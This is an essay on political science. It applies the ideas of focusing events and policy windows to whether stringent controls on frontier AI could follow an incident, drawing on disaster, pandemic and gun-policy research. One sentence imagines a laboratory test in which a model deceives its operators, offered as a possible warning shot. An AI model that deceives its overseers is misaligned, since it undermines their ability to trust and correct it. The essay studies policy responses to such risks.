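# Focusing events and the political feasibility of stringent controls on advanced AI

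## What focusing events, policy windows and stringent controls are

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Air crashes, oil spills and terrorist attacks are the usual examples. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments sometimes legislate within weeks on a problem they have neglected for years, and why other disasters get heavy news coverage but don't change the law. A policy window is the short period in which a proposal that was politically hopeless can be adopted.

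The terms "focusing event" and "policy window" now appear in debates about artificial intelligence. Some people who want hard limits on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) think that governments will not impose them in ordinary politics but would after a bad enough incident. Others doubt this, or think it is a poor way to make law. The disagreement is hard to settle without defining terms, because "incident", "attention" and "control" can each mean very different things.

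### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and published his account in 1984. He described three streams of activity that run side by side, mostly independently of one another. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon rejected the textbook sequence of the time, in which a policymaker identifies a problem, the bureaucracy works out some options, and the policymaker then picks the best.

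The problem stream contains all the conditions that compete for official attention. Policymakers take only a fraction of them seriously, and the size of a problem does not determine which ones. The policy stream contains proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, lobbyists and academics circulate ideas, criticise them and rework them until other specialists can accept them, a slow process Kingdon called softening. A proposal that survives this process is technically workable, fits the specialists' values, has an acceptable cost, and has some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

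A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. Attention to a problem comes and goes quickly, while a serious proposal takes years to develop, so the proposal generally has to exist before the attention arrives. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for advocates who invest effort in a proposal and push it when a window opens. He wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", looking for a problem to attach them to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that sustained attention to a problem may depend on policymakers knowing that a solution exists, since few politicians want to dwell on something they can do nothing about.

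A disaster, a change of government or a shift in public mood can open a policy window, and elections do so at predictable times. The Commons Library's *Resources Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, following Kingdon, lists several reasons a window closes: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, people decide that nothing will come of it, or no single alternative emerges. The last could easily apply to AI, where the people alarmed by an incident might split between audits, licences and an outright halt.

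Later scholars have divided the window in two. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a model by Herweg and colleagues with an "agenda window", in which a problem is joined to a proposal, and a separate "decision window", in which the proposal passes or fails. Votes, vetoes and party discipline matter most in the decision window. Signé also reports a revision by Øvald, who argues that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to act, not a finished proposal. For example, a president might promise after an AI incident to get the technology under control, but what that means would still have to be negotiated.

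Researchers have applied Kingdon's scheme so widely that some caution is warranted. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that used it, and they repeat an earlier reviewer's complaint that analysts use the same terms but define them differently. Looking back at nearly any law, one can find a problem, a proposal and a mood that came together. The scheme is more useful for listing what has to be in place than for making predictions.

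### Birkland's narrower definition

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that Kingdon used "focusing event" for three different things: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. Such symbols sharpen something people already vaguely sense, and advocates create them all the time. Personal experience may move a senator to take up a cause, but it has no public date or place. Only a crisis or disaster is an event in the ordinary sense, and Birkland proposes reserving "focusing event" for that.

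Birkland's own definition, from a 1997 book, starts with an event that is sudden, which leaves nobody time to prepare and lets those responsible present it as bad luck. The event is also relatively rare. Birkland raises the possibility that events such as hurricanes and school shootings could stop focusing attention if they become frequent. The event can reasonably be called harmful or said to reveal possible future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. This concentration matters a great deal. Flying is safer than driving, but an air crash kills many people at one time and in one place, so aviation has focusing events and road traffic mostly does not. Policymakers and the public also learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials get no head start in deciding what it means.

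The clause about place is hard to apply to software. A failure in a widely used model might affect users in a hundred countries, with only a few in each. The phrase "community of interest" helps somewhat, since the patients of one hospital group or the customers of one bank would qualify. An AI incident with thinly spread victims would less clearly count as a focusing event.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will draw. The word "potential" also prevents a circular argument. If only events that changed policy counted as focusing events, then focusing events would change policy by definition, and the many disasters that didn't change policy would be ignored. In his work, Birkland looked for effects over the two years after an event.

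The 2019 paper also retracts Birkland's earlier view that an event clarifies its own causes. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and underfunded school programmes. Congress enacted harsher criminal penalties and funded school security, roughly the measures within its constitutional and political reach. Attribution, the public and official judgement of what caused an event, varied widely, and the limits on what Congress could do did much to narrow it.

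### Warning shots, near misses, indicators and slow crises

People who worry about AI tend to say "warning shot" where a political scientist would say "focusing event". A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger believable. The two concepts overlap because Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes revealing future harm, but an event can be one without being the other. A fatal crash caused by a driverless lorry could dominate the news without revealing anything about frontier models. A laboratory test in which a model deceives its operators could persuade specialists that something much worse is coming, but never reach the public. To produce limits on frontier AI, an event probably has to be both a warning shot and a focusing event.

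A near miss does little or no harm, though it could have done a lot. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 roughly fits this definition because it did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. Birkland compared how industries behaved in Congress after accidents. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, oil companies testified less often than before and avoided naming the spill. The nuclear industry testified readily after Three Mile Island and argued that its layers of backup systems had worked. Critics had trouble answering this because they had no victims to point to. Birkland also cites research by Baumgartner and Jones that dates the collapse of the nuclear industry's political support to 1974, five years before the accident that many people blame for the end of American nuclear power. After a near miss in AI, a developer could likewise argue that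 its safeguards had worked.

An indicator is a statistic that tracks a problem, such as the unemployment rate or the number of reported crimes. Indicators usually change slowly, which gives governments time to plan. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes tracking types of AI incident through six phases of emergence, much as epidemiologists track diseases, with different measures for each phase. Tracking incidents this way could show that a type of failure is becoming common before any single case makes the front page.

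Slow crises have no moment of onset that everybody shares. Droughts, recessions and rising seas belong here, and so, arguably, do pandemics.

### COVID-19 as a test

Commentators routinely called COVID-19 a focusing event. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland (2021), tested whether it was one. To measure attention, they first counted *New York Times* stories about COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian influenza and swine influenza, and mentions of them in the Congressional Record, which logs what members say on the floor. The counts covered each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They then used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts, to relate both series to the World Health Organization's case numbers.

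COVID-19 stood out in both the Congressional Record and newspapers. The paper reports that a rise of one standard deviation in cases, about 1.73 million, went with almost 70% more entries in the Record and more than 300% more newspaper stories. These figures seem to come from reading the regression coefficients (0.706 and 3.394) directly as percentages. Models of this type normally use a logarithmic scale, on which the coefficients would mean about a doubling of entries and a thirtyfold rise in stories. COVID-19 ranks above other outbreaks on either reading. The size of the effect is less certain because, as the paper notes, it rests on nine months of pandemic data.

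Attention is only part of the definition, however, and the pandemic met only some of the other criteria. It was rare and harmful, and it revealed further harms. But it was not sudden, since Chinese officials reported the first cluster on 31 December 2019 and the United States found its first case on 20 January. It was global, so it had no definable place. Officials and the public also learned of it at different times. American health agencies were issuing protocols and activating their response in the first week of January, while widespread news coverage began only in February and March. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition.

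Congress's next steps are more directly relevant to AI. It passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. All of them dealt with testing, care, money or flexibility in existing programmes, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. An event can therefore take over the agenda and produce laws quickly, yet leave the source of the danger largely unchanged. The researchers expected deeper reform once the emergency receded, so this finding applies only to the first months.

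They suggest treating events and indicators as ends of a continuum, based on how quickly cases mount and how long the effects last. SARS cases mounted quickly in 2003 and the outbreak soon ended, which is the ordinary pattern for a focusing event. Avian influenza cases mounted slowly over years, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 cases mounted quickly and the effects lasted, and a crisis like that can open several policy windows in succession. A long run of AI-enabled cyberattacks might resemble COVID-19 more than a plane crash.

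There is disagreement over whether the COVID-19 pandemic was a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example of a massive global one. The paper used Google searches to compare public interest in 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest fell markedly during the pandemic and did not recover, which the paper attributes to the flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation. The disagreement over the label is mostly about terminology. The hurricane result is more troubling for anyone counting on an AI incident to draw public attention, because it suggests that the same sort of event may now draw less attention than it once did. However, the sample is small, and the storms differed in many ways besides their dates.

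### ChatGPT's launch as a test

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat the launch and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event. It meets some clauses of Birkland's definition but not others. It was sudden for most people outside the field, and politicians and the public learned of it at the same time. But it injured nobody in any obvious way, it had no location, and people disagreed about whether it revealed future harm. It fits Kingdon's older, looser notion much better, both as a symbol that caught on and as a personal experience, since any legislator could try it.

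Even so, Washington paid more attention to AI's dangers after ChatGPT's launch. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analysed 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to events or indicators that pointed to social and ethical problems. Within a year of the launch, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, which Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023) discusses. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, companies described themselves as firmly in favour of regulation during 2023, but after the politics changed, the industry responded to calls for accountability by warning of lost innovation.

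Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* suggests that so little held because the window opened before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared, so advocates were asking for rules on technology that did not yet exist. On this view, ChatGPT drew attention without causing the harm that would have justified strong measures. Khanal and colleagues conclude instead that the launch further concentrated power in large technology companies. The two accounts are compatible, since a company with a widely discussed product is also a policy entrepreneur, usually with more funding than its critics.

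Timing can also mislead people about what caused a policy. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* notes that China issued its rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media, on 25 November 2022. That was five days before ChatGPT came out. If the rules had followed the launch, many people would have credited the launch for them.

### Political feasibility and the stringency scale

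In its fuller sense, political feasibility is the chance that a government adopts a measure, enforces it and keeps it, given the interests, institutions and opinions of the time. The term is often used more narrowly, to mean only whether a bill could pass. Signé stresses that adoption and implementation are separate phases, and that there is often a gap between the policy a government adopts and the results it gets. A licensing law with no inspectors would be one example. A later government can also undo a measure, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

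Measures also vary widely in strictness. The scale below ranks them and gives one example at each level. "Compute" here means the chips and data-centre capacity developers use to train and run AI models.

| Level | Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pledges and hearings | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies to the US Senate in 2023 |
| 1 | Disclosure and incident reports | A 2025 California law makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state |
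| 2 | Required tests or audits | The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them, including by adversarial testing |
| 3 | Power to block or withdraw a model | The same Act lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| 4 | Caps or licences for training compute | A developer would need a licence before any training run above a set number of operations (hypothetical) |
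| 5 | A halt to development | A government moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which an open letter of March 2023 sought if laboratories would not pause by themselves |

A stringent control is a binding measure at level 3 or above. A voluntary pause would not count, even if every major laboratory joined it. Most of what people propose after an incident falls below level 3. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* names mandatory incident reporting (level 1) and audits (level 2) among its remedies. It also names recertification, a periodic renewal of approval, which reaches level 3 only if a model that fails has to leave the market.

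Rules with similar wording can be at very different levels. Biden's executive order set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but developers who crossed it only had to report to the government, which is level 1. A rule with the same threshold that required developers to get permission first would be level 4 and would meet much stronger resistance.

The numbers show only the order of the levels, so the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. A demanding audit regime could constrain a company more than a power of withdrawal that no regulator is willing to use. The scale also does not measure whether controls are desirable, so people who oppose level 5 can use it as well as people who support it.

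### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting stringent controls to follow an AI incident comes down to five premises.

1. A serious AI incident comes early enough to act on.
2. It seizes attention, and the public and officials blame AI for it.
3. That attention becomes binding law or orders.
4. The law or orders restrict frontier AI and not something else.
5. The restriction lasts.

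Each of these conditions can fail even when the earlier ones are met. The incident may come only after dangerous systems are already widespread, or may itself be the catastrophe that controls were meant to prevent. Even if it is vivid and early, officials may attribute it to criminals, a careless operator or a foreign state. Attention may end in hearings and a commitment to act, a stage where Øvald's revision of the agenda window gives reason to expect failure. A legislature can also act quickly on a problem related to the cause rather than the cause itself, as Congress did with its pandemic laws and its response to Columbine. And the next executive can revoke a measure adopted by executive order.

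Modest doubts about each premise add up because all five have to hold. Nobody has measured the probabilities, but suppose for illustration that each premise has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is then about 17% (0.7^5). At 80% each, it is about 33%. These figures somewhat understate the prospects for stringent controls, because several incidents would mean several attempts, and an election can open a policy window without a disaster.

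Advocates usually also claim that preparation raises the odds of the last three premises, namely that attention turns into binding rules, that the rules reach frontier AI, and that they endure. A prepared proposal is one that its supporters have drafted, argued for and won allies for before the event that makes it adoptable. The reasoning comes from Kingdon, whose policy stream moves too slowly to produce a workable scheme for licensing compute in the few weeks after a shock. In the same illustrative arithmetic, if the first two premises each have a 70% chance and the other three each have a 50% chance, the whole chain has a 6% chance. If preparation raises those three to 70%, the chance for the whole chain nearly triples to 17%, which is still well short of likely.

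Opponents can prepare as well. Birkland observes that after a disaster, those who want change must get a measure passed before the pressure fades, while defenders of the status quo need only resist until then.

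## How often disasters change policy

The argument's third premise is that attention turns into binding law. Political scientists have long studied this question, but for earthquakes, oil spills and shootings rather than AI. They broadly agree that disasters attract attention but disagree about how often new laws follow, and few have measured how strict those laws are.

### Four kinds of disaster

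Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States to find out why some disasters attract more official attention than others. His later lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), lists the five variables his model uses to explain attention: news coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, the number of participants in the discussion, and the tone of what they say about existing policy. To study legislation, Birkland matched laws to the events that came before them.

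Earthquakes had the longest record of changing policy. Birkland lists fifteen laws and programmes from 1933 to 1994, all but one of them Californian. Five followed the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, including acts on hospital safety and on zoning near faults. Two followed the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, so a disaster in another country can be enough to prompt new measures. The only hurricane he could name with comparable influence on state policy was Andrew, which struck southern Florida in 1992.

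The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased out single-hulled tankers, a much stricter measure than requiring disclosure. Three Mile Island, which left no visible damage, had less concrete results, and Birkland adds that the political arena was already highly polarised.

Earthquakes and oil spills led to substantial legislation, while hurricanes and nuclear accidents mostly didn't. However, the laws are only loosely matched to events. Birkland credits the national earthquake act of 1977 to "various" earthquakes, including one in Alaska thirteen years earlier. California has damaging earthquakes so often that almost any seismic law will follow fairly soon after one.

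### Why earthquakes produced more law than hurricanes

Birkland's main finding is that whether a disaster changes policy depends on how the people who work on the problem are organised, as well as on the disaster's size. No mass movement demands better protection from natural hazards, so the pressure has to come from experts, who must push for mitigation (reducing damage in advance) when everybody else wants relief.

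Earthquake experts took a long time to become influential. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local boosters played down the danger, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America that same year. The danger was harder to deny after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake damaged schools in the Los Angeles area, and California passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. Structural engineering matured over the next three decades. By the mid-1970s the field had professional societies, a sympathetic senator, Alan Cranston, and an advocate, Frank Press, who became President Carter's science adviser. Congress created the national earthquake programme in 1977. There were fewer hurricane specialists, and Congress did not create a national windstorm programme until 2004. It modelled that programme on the earthquake programme and passed it as part of the bill that renewed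 the earlier one.

Newspaper coverage of hurricanes and earthquakes differed in a similar way. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland sorted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Of 376 stories on hurricanes, 363 concerned a particular storm. Of 345 stories on earthquakes, 210 did not report on a particular earthquake, and many of those discussed future risk or the science. At congressional hearings about a specific disaster, witnesses mostly discussed relief, whether the disaster was an earthquake or a hurricane. At other hearings, hurricane witnesses still discussed relief, while earthquake witnesses discussed the national programme, so earthquake experts were evidently doing much of their work between disasters.

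But expert organisation is only one of several differences that Birkland lists. Earthquakes come without warning, which increases dread, while people can prepare for a hurricane or leave. Large earthquakes hit California repeatedly, so the state built up the capacity to apply what it learned, whereas large hurricanes are fewer and more scattered. Earthquake mitigation relies mostly on engineering, but hurricane mitigation often relies on restricting where people may build, which is unpopular. Nobody can say how much of the result expert organisation explains, because the comparison covers only two types of hazard and they differ in at least five ways.

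Hurricane Andrew also suggests that a disaster's size can make up for some of the disadvantages. It exposed shoddy construction, poor enforcement of building codes and insurers' vulnerability to catastrophic losses. Florida changed the South Florida building code and its enforcement, set up a catastrophe fund, and later began spending $10 million a year to reduce hurricane losses. AI arguably resembles earthquakes in having a committed community of specialists, and hurricanes in that some proposed remedies would stop people from building what they want.

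### How groups expand or contain an issue

Experts and advocates also face people who would rather keep a disaster off the agenda. The best-known account of this contest is the theory of "punctuated equilibrium", which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied to policy in 1993. In their theory, most policies barely change for long periods, and then a few suddenly change a great deal.

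Cairney (2011) explains the stable periods in *Punctuated Equilibrium*. Senior politicians can attend to only a few issues, so they leave the rest to officials and the interest groups that advise them. A small circle may then hold a "policy monopoly", controlling both the decisions and the accepted way of describing the problem. Its members keep outsiders away by presenting the problem as largely solved, or as too dull or technical for anyone else.

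Excluded groups try to involve more people in the issue. They may appeal to the public, or they may take the issue to a court, a different legislative committee or another level of government, which is called venue shopping. New participants describe the problem in new ways, which attracts more participants, and the monopoly can collapse. Baumgartner and Jones found that this had happened in American policy on tobacco, pesticides, trucking and nuclear power, among other fields.

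After a disaster, outsiders have a chance to push for policy change, and the firms involved try to prevent it by promoting their own explanation of the cause. Birkland's lecture gives examples from research with Nath on corporate crises. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the competing explanations included an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. The fast-food chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers for a food-poisoning outbreak, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor for a fatal crash. If the public accepts such an explanation, the captain or contractor can be replaced without changing the rules for the whole industry. These efforts don't always succeed, and Birkland notes that ValuJet had few allies to speak up for it.

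Baumgartner and Jones warn against equating a punctuation with a single event. An event may start a process that runs for years, with each change making the next easier. This complicates counting how often disasters change policy. Researchers who count only laws passed within two years could miss an incident's contribution to a law passed ten years later, but if they extend the period to ten years, they could credit the incident with a law that would have passed anyway.

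### How quickly attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". The public at first ignores an existing problem, then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, grows more aware of what a solution would cost, gradually loses interest, and finally gives the problem only occasional attention. Downs used environmental policy as his example and relied on his own impressions rather than measurements.

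*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs had not said whether governments act before public interest fades. This matters because an agency founded at the peak of interest has staff, a budget and clients, and it doesn't disappear when interest declines. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea by coding 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. These included new bodies, abolitions, and "successions", in which a new body replaces an old one.

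Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In environmental policy, for example, two-thirds of the changes came in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood also report that activity fell after a peak but stayed above its earlier level, by 66% on average in the five areas they used for the comparison. Much of the later activity was succession, the reworking of what already existed. In commerce, successions made up 38% of changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s.

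The 66% figure is probably too high, because the periods were unequal. The "1930s" covered less than seven years and the "1970s" twelve and a half. Counted per year, transport had slightly less activity after its peak than before it, though defence, international affairs and welfare still had more. Many of the peaks came from wars and economic depression. Organisational change is also a weak measure of strictness, since a government can move an office between departments without giving it new powers.

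Despite those flaws, the study gives some support for setting up a modest institution while attention is high. An office that only collects incident reports would be at level 1 on the stringency scale, but later reformers could build on it. The same inertia could instead keep a weak arrangement in place for decades.

### Whether governments learn from disasters

Governments can pass a law after a disaster without working out what went wrong. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) describes five common responses to disasters, including these four. In one, officials change policy abruptly with little study of the event. In another, they publish an investigation that states the obvious or protects the government; Birkland's example is the White House report on Hurricane Katrina. In a third, they investigate but then make policy changes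 that have little to do with the recommendations. In a fourth, investigators do careful work and nobody acts on it, as has happened with some aviation accidents.

Birkland counts only the fifth response, in which a thorough investigation leads to relevant changes, as real learning. For example, after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, an independent board traced the loss to foam debris, and NASA had to inspect heat shields more closely and prevent such damage. Birkland judges that such learning does not happen very often, though he gives no count, so this is an expert's impression. He calls many official reports "fantasy learning documents" because their authors write them mainly to show that something is being done.

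Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists fifteen US federal laws on natural hazards from 1950 to 2004, but many of them mainly expanded or reorganised relief. From 1988 to mid-1996, the government's main mitigation grants came to less than 2% of what it spent on general disaster relief. States could get those grants only after a disaster had struck, although experts agreed that mitigation should be done beforehand. Birkland's explanation is that quick, generous relief wins more political support than the same money spent on preventing future losses.

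Two of the programmes he describes show that a policy may be adopted but never start, or start but not last. Congress passed a flood insurance act in 1956, but the House refused to fund it and the programme never started. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency created Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for hazards. Supporters credited it with limiting damage in Seattle in a 2001 earthquake. The Bush administration ended it that same year, which was easy because the project was an executive initiative that Congress had never required.

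### What larger samples show

Most research on disasters and policy consists of case studies. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) instead compared 85 countries. Under a UN agreement, governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 goals for reducing disaster risk. The study tested whether a country's average score improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 if its disasters in the first period had been more frequent or more severe than in its own past.

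The relationship between disasters and policy improvement was very weak and slightly negative, whether disasters were measured by number, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Japan reported no change after the earthquake and tsunami of 2011. Chile, which also suffered unusually high losses, had the second-largest improvement in the sample.

Of the 85 countries, 63 reported progress, which may be the most useful figure for judging case studies. Someone who looked for improvement in a country after a recent disaster would usually have found it, but improvement was also common in countries without one, which can't be seen by studying only places where disaster struck.

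The result relies on officials' grades of their own governments, and a general score could easily miss one strict new law. The study also combined all of a country's disasters over several years, including many floods and storms that few people outside the area would remember. The finding is strong evidence against the idea that more disaster damage generally means more reform, but weaker evidence about a single event that shocks a whole country.

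Mass shootings come closer to that kind of event. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, gathered 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all fifty US states, covering 1990 to 2014. They compared changes in legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with changes in other states over the same period. Because the timing of a shooting is close to random, this design can separate its effect from general trends much better than a case study can.

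A mass shooting led to about 15% more firearm bills in the state where it happened over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number of bills by about 2.3%. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. This fits Birkland's view that concentrated harm attracts more attention.

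In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions more than doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, whichever party was in control. They point out that gun-rights supporters were better organised, and that gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Republican legislators could also present arming teachers as a solution to the same event. Attention here helped those who already had power and a ready proposal, although many accounts of focusing events assume that it helps people who want more regulation.

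The estimates for tightening are imprecise, so they do not rule out a real effect. Coders agreed on a clear direction for only 37% of the laws. The method also can't detect the effect of a shooting that changed opinion in every state at once. Shootings that killed ten or more people produced a significant increase in tightening laws under both parties, though this result rests on eleven cases, each covering one state in one year. A very large event may therefore affect policy differently from an ordinary one.

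### A base rate for stringent controls

The case literature can't show how often events comparable to an AI incident have led to stringent controls, partly because of how researchers choose cases. *Policy Shock* is a large collection on regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they studied cases in which regulatory change typically did follow, because they wanted to know how it happens. They name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings as crises that perhaps produced no significant regulatory change, and the acid rain programme of 1990 as a major reform that no crisis preceded.

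This choice suits their purpose, but it means the share of successes in the book can't be treated as a probability. Fame creates a similar bias even when researchers don't intend it. People remember the Exxon Valdez spill partly because a law followed, while spills that changed nothing are harder to recall and less attractive to study.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), by one of the editors, lists eight kinds of response to a crisis: replacing personnel, gathering or disclosing more information, delegating to private actors such as insurers, tightening standards, raising penalties, reorganising agencies, funding research, and creating economic incentives. Wiener adds that some crises bring only cosmetic change. Of these responses to an AI incident, only tighter standards would be likely to reach level 3, and only if a model that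 failed them had to be withheld or withdrawn. A study could therefore record "policy change" after every incident even if no government had adopted a stringent control.

None of the quantitative studies recorded whether a regulator gained the power to stop an activity. Peters and Hogwood counted reorganisations, Nohrstedt and colleagues used governments' own scores, and Luca and colleagues recorded whether a law tightened or loosened restrictions but not by how much.

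Governments sometimes go that far. The phase-out of single-hulled tankers removed a whole class of ship from American waters. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the Obama administration suspended deepwater drilling, close to a level 5 measure for one part of an industry, and lifted the suspension within months. These cases show that strict measures can follow a disaster, but not how often they do.

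The literature does not yet support a numerical base rate for measures at level 3 or above. To estimate one, researchers would have to list every event that met a fixed definition before checking what followed. They would then rate the strictest measure adopted within a set time, note whether it survived, and compare the results with periods that had no such event. The two studies with proper comparisons suggest that an ordinary event adds little to the chance of stricter rules, and the results for the deadliest shootings suggest that an exceptional event may add more. A forecaster who puts the chance at 50% or 70% is relying on judgement about the particular incident and government.

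## Which AI incidents seize attention and are blamed on AI

An AI incident can draw far more or far less attention to AI than its harm would suggest. This affects the argument's first two premises, that a serious incident comes early enough to act on, and that it seizes attention and people blame AI for it. Between November 2025 and July 2026, AI models did most or all of the work in several cyberattacks. Only the last caused a lasting political reaction, so comparing them gives some idea of what an event needs to cause one.

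### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In August 2026, some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to bring about effective action. The last column of the table below shows whether each condition depends mainly on the event or on the society that experiences it.

| Condition | What it requires | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
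| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people now know | The event |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Both |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Both |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive quickly enough for people to share a moment of alarm | The event |
| Unexpected | It lies well outside what the audience thought plausible | The society |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, whether or not they are right | The society |
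| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI | The society |
| Response available | A well-formed proposal already exists and has well-placed advocates | The society |

The first two conditions correspond to the first premise and the next four to the second. Backlash determines whether attention leads towards restrictions or away from them. Kingdon's policy stream supplies an available response. Because half of the conditions depend mainly on the society, the same event could succeed as a warning shot in one country and fail in another.

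The demand for surprise may be too strict. Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, among other things, that it be sudden and relatively rare, but an event can meet that definition without contradicting what people expected. Californians live with frequent earthquakes and still passed laws after them. Needing surprise also puts advocates in an awkward position, because every warning they publish makes the event less surprising. But people who have heard the warnings may understand more quickly what has happened.

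The conditions are based on judgement and a few historical examples rather than a sample of events. The people who proposed them concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, so governments should act without waiting for one. That conclusion suits people who already wanted a halt, which is a good reason to check the conditions against particular cases.

### A pandemic made with AI help

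COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. A pandemic on that scale would attract attention and surprise most people, but it could be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists have not settled how COVID-19 began or where the 1918 influenza came from. Even if investigators established that someone had engineered a pathogen, the organism might show no sign that AI had helped. Early official suspicions can also be wrong, as they were after the anthrax letters of 2001.

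The best evidence would probably be a chatbot company's records. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into such questions during the summer of 2025. Most concerned poisons. Companies can therefore notice some dangerous questions, but connecting one to an outbreak months later would be much harder. The company would need to have kept the conversation and be willing to hand it over, and it would have no record if the person had used a downloaded model.

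Even clear proof that AI helped cause a pandemic might not turn people against AI. Scientists would be using AI to design vaccines and track the disease, and governments could reasonably decide they needed more AI. A severe pandemic might also occupy governments for years while AI development continued, in which case the warning would not be timely.

### An attack on infrastructure

In 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States, and held its billing systems to ransom. They did no physical damage and never reached the systems that control the pipeline, but the company suspended operations and the region ran short of fuel. Drivers queued and panic-bought fuel, prices jumped, and the White House intervened. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom.

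Earlier attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid were more sophisticated and interrupted the power supply itself. In 2015 attackers compromised three distribution companies and cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours. In 2016 they briefly took a substation outside Kyiv offline, though they had meant to cause longer-lasting damage. Neither attack drew much attention outside the security community.

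The contrast suggests that disruption to daily life draws more attention than technical severity. But the pipeline also served Americans, whose troubles get far more coverage in the American press, while Ukraine's existing conflict with Russia could have overshadowed the incident there. Still, a fuel shortage affects people who know nothing about computer security, so an AI-assisted attack would probably get more attention by stopping petrol, wages or hospital appointments than by using an ingenious new method.

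People could easily blame such an attack on criminals, a foreign state, or a utility that had neglected its security, rather than on AI. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and a month later nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University argued at a conference in Dublin that failures in banking and other critical systems could reduce public trust in institutions and governments more than in AI itself (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). If a hostile state carried out the attack during a crisis, few people would be thinking about model developers.

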